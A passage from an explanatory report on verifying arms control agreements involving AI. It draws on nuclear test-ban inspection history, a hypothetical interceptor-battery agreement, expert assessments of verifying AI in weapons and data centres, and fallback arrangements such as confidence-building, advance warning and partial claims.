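The plan for 20 inspections implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose five of them were secret tests and inspecting one always revealed it. If inspectors chose tremors at random, they would have a 68% chance of catching at least one test with 20 inspections, 31% with seven and 14% with three. They could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but no calculation could show how high the chance of being caught had to be to deter Moscow.

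Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, which left a gap of only two or three. Part of the disagreement may have come from a misunderstanding. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials left two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

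Khrushchev had reasons unrelated to detecting tests for keeping the number of inspections low. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. On 15 July 1963 he withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to a telegram summarised in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

American officials disagreed among themselves too. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's secretary of state, would have accepted an imperfect system that discouraged cheating, but conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad one. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that a treaty carried some risk but thought the United States would be in greater danger without one. The 9.5% chance that the host is cheating in the battery example should likewise be compared with the danger of having no agreement, when nothing would forbid the host from converting every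 battery to attack.

Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* examines American debates over test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton. Daley concludes from Gallagher's history that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Instruments have known error rates, and evidence limits what anyone can reasonably claim, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

They can also exploit that risk. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and said any possibility of evasion ruled out a ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties of monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw. It concludes that the main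 obstacle was several US administrations' unwillingness to face the real question of whether to limit testing further. The preface to Krass's book likewise observes that arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

Not every doubt about the evidence is a pretext for rejecting it. A critic who says the host could hide a second computer in one of the batteries is right. The government should ask what the host would gain from that computer, how likely inspectors are to find it, and whether the critic would drop the objection if inspectors could find it.

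### How experts judge the prospects

Harack and colleagues' rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons improves only from "very limited" to "limited" after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centres, their answer changes from "no" to "yes" over the same period.

Pessimism about verifying weapons comes partly from the tradeoff between transparency and security, and from the lack of hardware that could prove which model is installed. Proving that a state used a weapon lawfully is even harder, because engineers would have to turn legal rules into something a computer can check, or the state would have to let people study records of its military operations.

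Their rating covers rules about the AI inside a weapon. They explicitly exclude limits on the weapon's general hardware and on where a state deploys it, so the rating applies to the example claim's promises about software and is little help in judging whether inspectors can confirm that an interceptor reaches only 15 km. They also chose pessimistic assumptions on purpose.

Lin (2025) is similarly pessimistic about verifying AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. He expects this to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections, and recommends that states reduce the risks of their own systems. His warning would apply to a battery that shared its command software with nuclear forces.

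Fujimoto and Benz say arms control is "unprepared" for the problems that advanced AI models will bring to warfare. They point to the lack of agreed measurements and to the fact that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI may also advance so quickly that an agreement's technical terms are out of date before negotiators finish writing it. They conclude that AI researchers should help develop new methods.

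Some opponents reject the goal itself. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses how much AI could add to a state's power. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that verification by counting and capping weapons does not suit AI, a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a limit on AI as a whole but weaker against the battery agreement, which counts interceptors and lets the host develop any AI it likes elsewhere.

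Drexler is the most optimistic, because he expects advanced AI itself to make verification workable. An essay in Lawfare claims only that verifying AI behaviour is possible but not trivial.

Daley accepts that AI will improve monitoring, but argues that this could leave less room for agreement. The host restricts access because it fears what a rival's AI could infer from inspection data, even years later. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter verification, and the stricter rules make the host more afraid of spying. AI can also help a state that is cheating hide its violations.

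Daley developed this argument for an agreement on training large models in data centres, where inspectors might collect continuous records of power and chip use. The same problem could arise if inspectors photographed the batteries or recorded their radar data. It is less likely to arise if they use a balance that shows only whether an interceptor weighs more than 100 kg, because that leaves hardly any data for a future AI to analyse. Daley recommends designing every check so that the host can see exactly what it discloses. He also wants rivals to test methods together before their positions become fixed, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

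In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they say the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also imposed limits. They acknowledge that governments find it harder to dismiss worst-case scenarios as the stakes rise. A government may tolerate a small chance of losing a few aircraft, but not the same chance of losing its ability to retaliate. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on how much harm a violation could do. Applying the strictest standard to every sentence of the battery claim would make the agreement fail over software changes that do little harm by themselves.

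### Settling for less than the full claim

If the evidence cannot support the whole claim, the parties could use the same tools for a more modest agreement.

| Arrangement | What the host would promise | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building | To show the batteries to visitors and explain how it tests their software | Refusing an agreed visit or giving false information |
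| Warning | To announce any new model, interceptor or site 30 days in advance | Making such a change without notice |
| Partial claim | To keep the declared launchers, reach and sites | Installing a longer-range interceptor or moving a battery |

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on AI and mention confidence-building measures as an alternative. These measures aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits on weapons. They could help two governments that fear an accident or a misunderstanding, but would do little to stop a government planning an attack, which could show visitors a harmless battery and convert the others for attack without breaking any promise.

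Daley prefers an agreement to give warning, which he calls a weaker bargain than a cap on what AI can do. Both sides could keep developing their systems, but each would have fewer surprises to prepare for. He cautions that a state expecting a lasting advantage from a secret lead would have no reason to join. The warning must also arrive early. If the rival discovers an undeclared model only after the host has installed it in all 50 batteries, the rival has learned something useful but lost the time the agreement was supposed to provide.

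A partial claim covers fewer things but keeps firm limits on them. Lamberth and Scharre, writing for the American think tank CNAS (2022), thought a ban on all military AI was infeasible but that rules on particular uses might work. The example host could limit its promises to what inspectors can measure, such as the interceptors' reach, the size of the launcher tubes and the location of each battery. It could then keep its model secret and update it at any time. The rival would have to assume that the model can recognise anything and that the battery may be passing target data to other weapons.

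The parties could also begin with a partial claim and add to it. Harack and colleagues suggest gradually shortening the delay before a state opens its sealed records. The host might open its launch records after a year at first, then after six months, and eventually after a week. With a one-year delay, however, a false record could go undetected for a year, so the rival would be unwise to dismantle any of its own defences based on those records.
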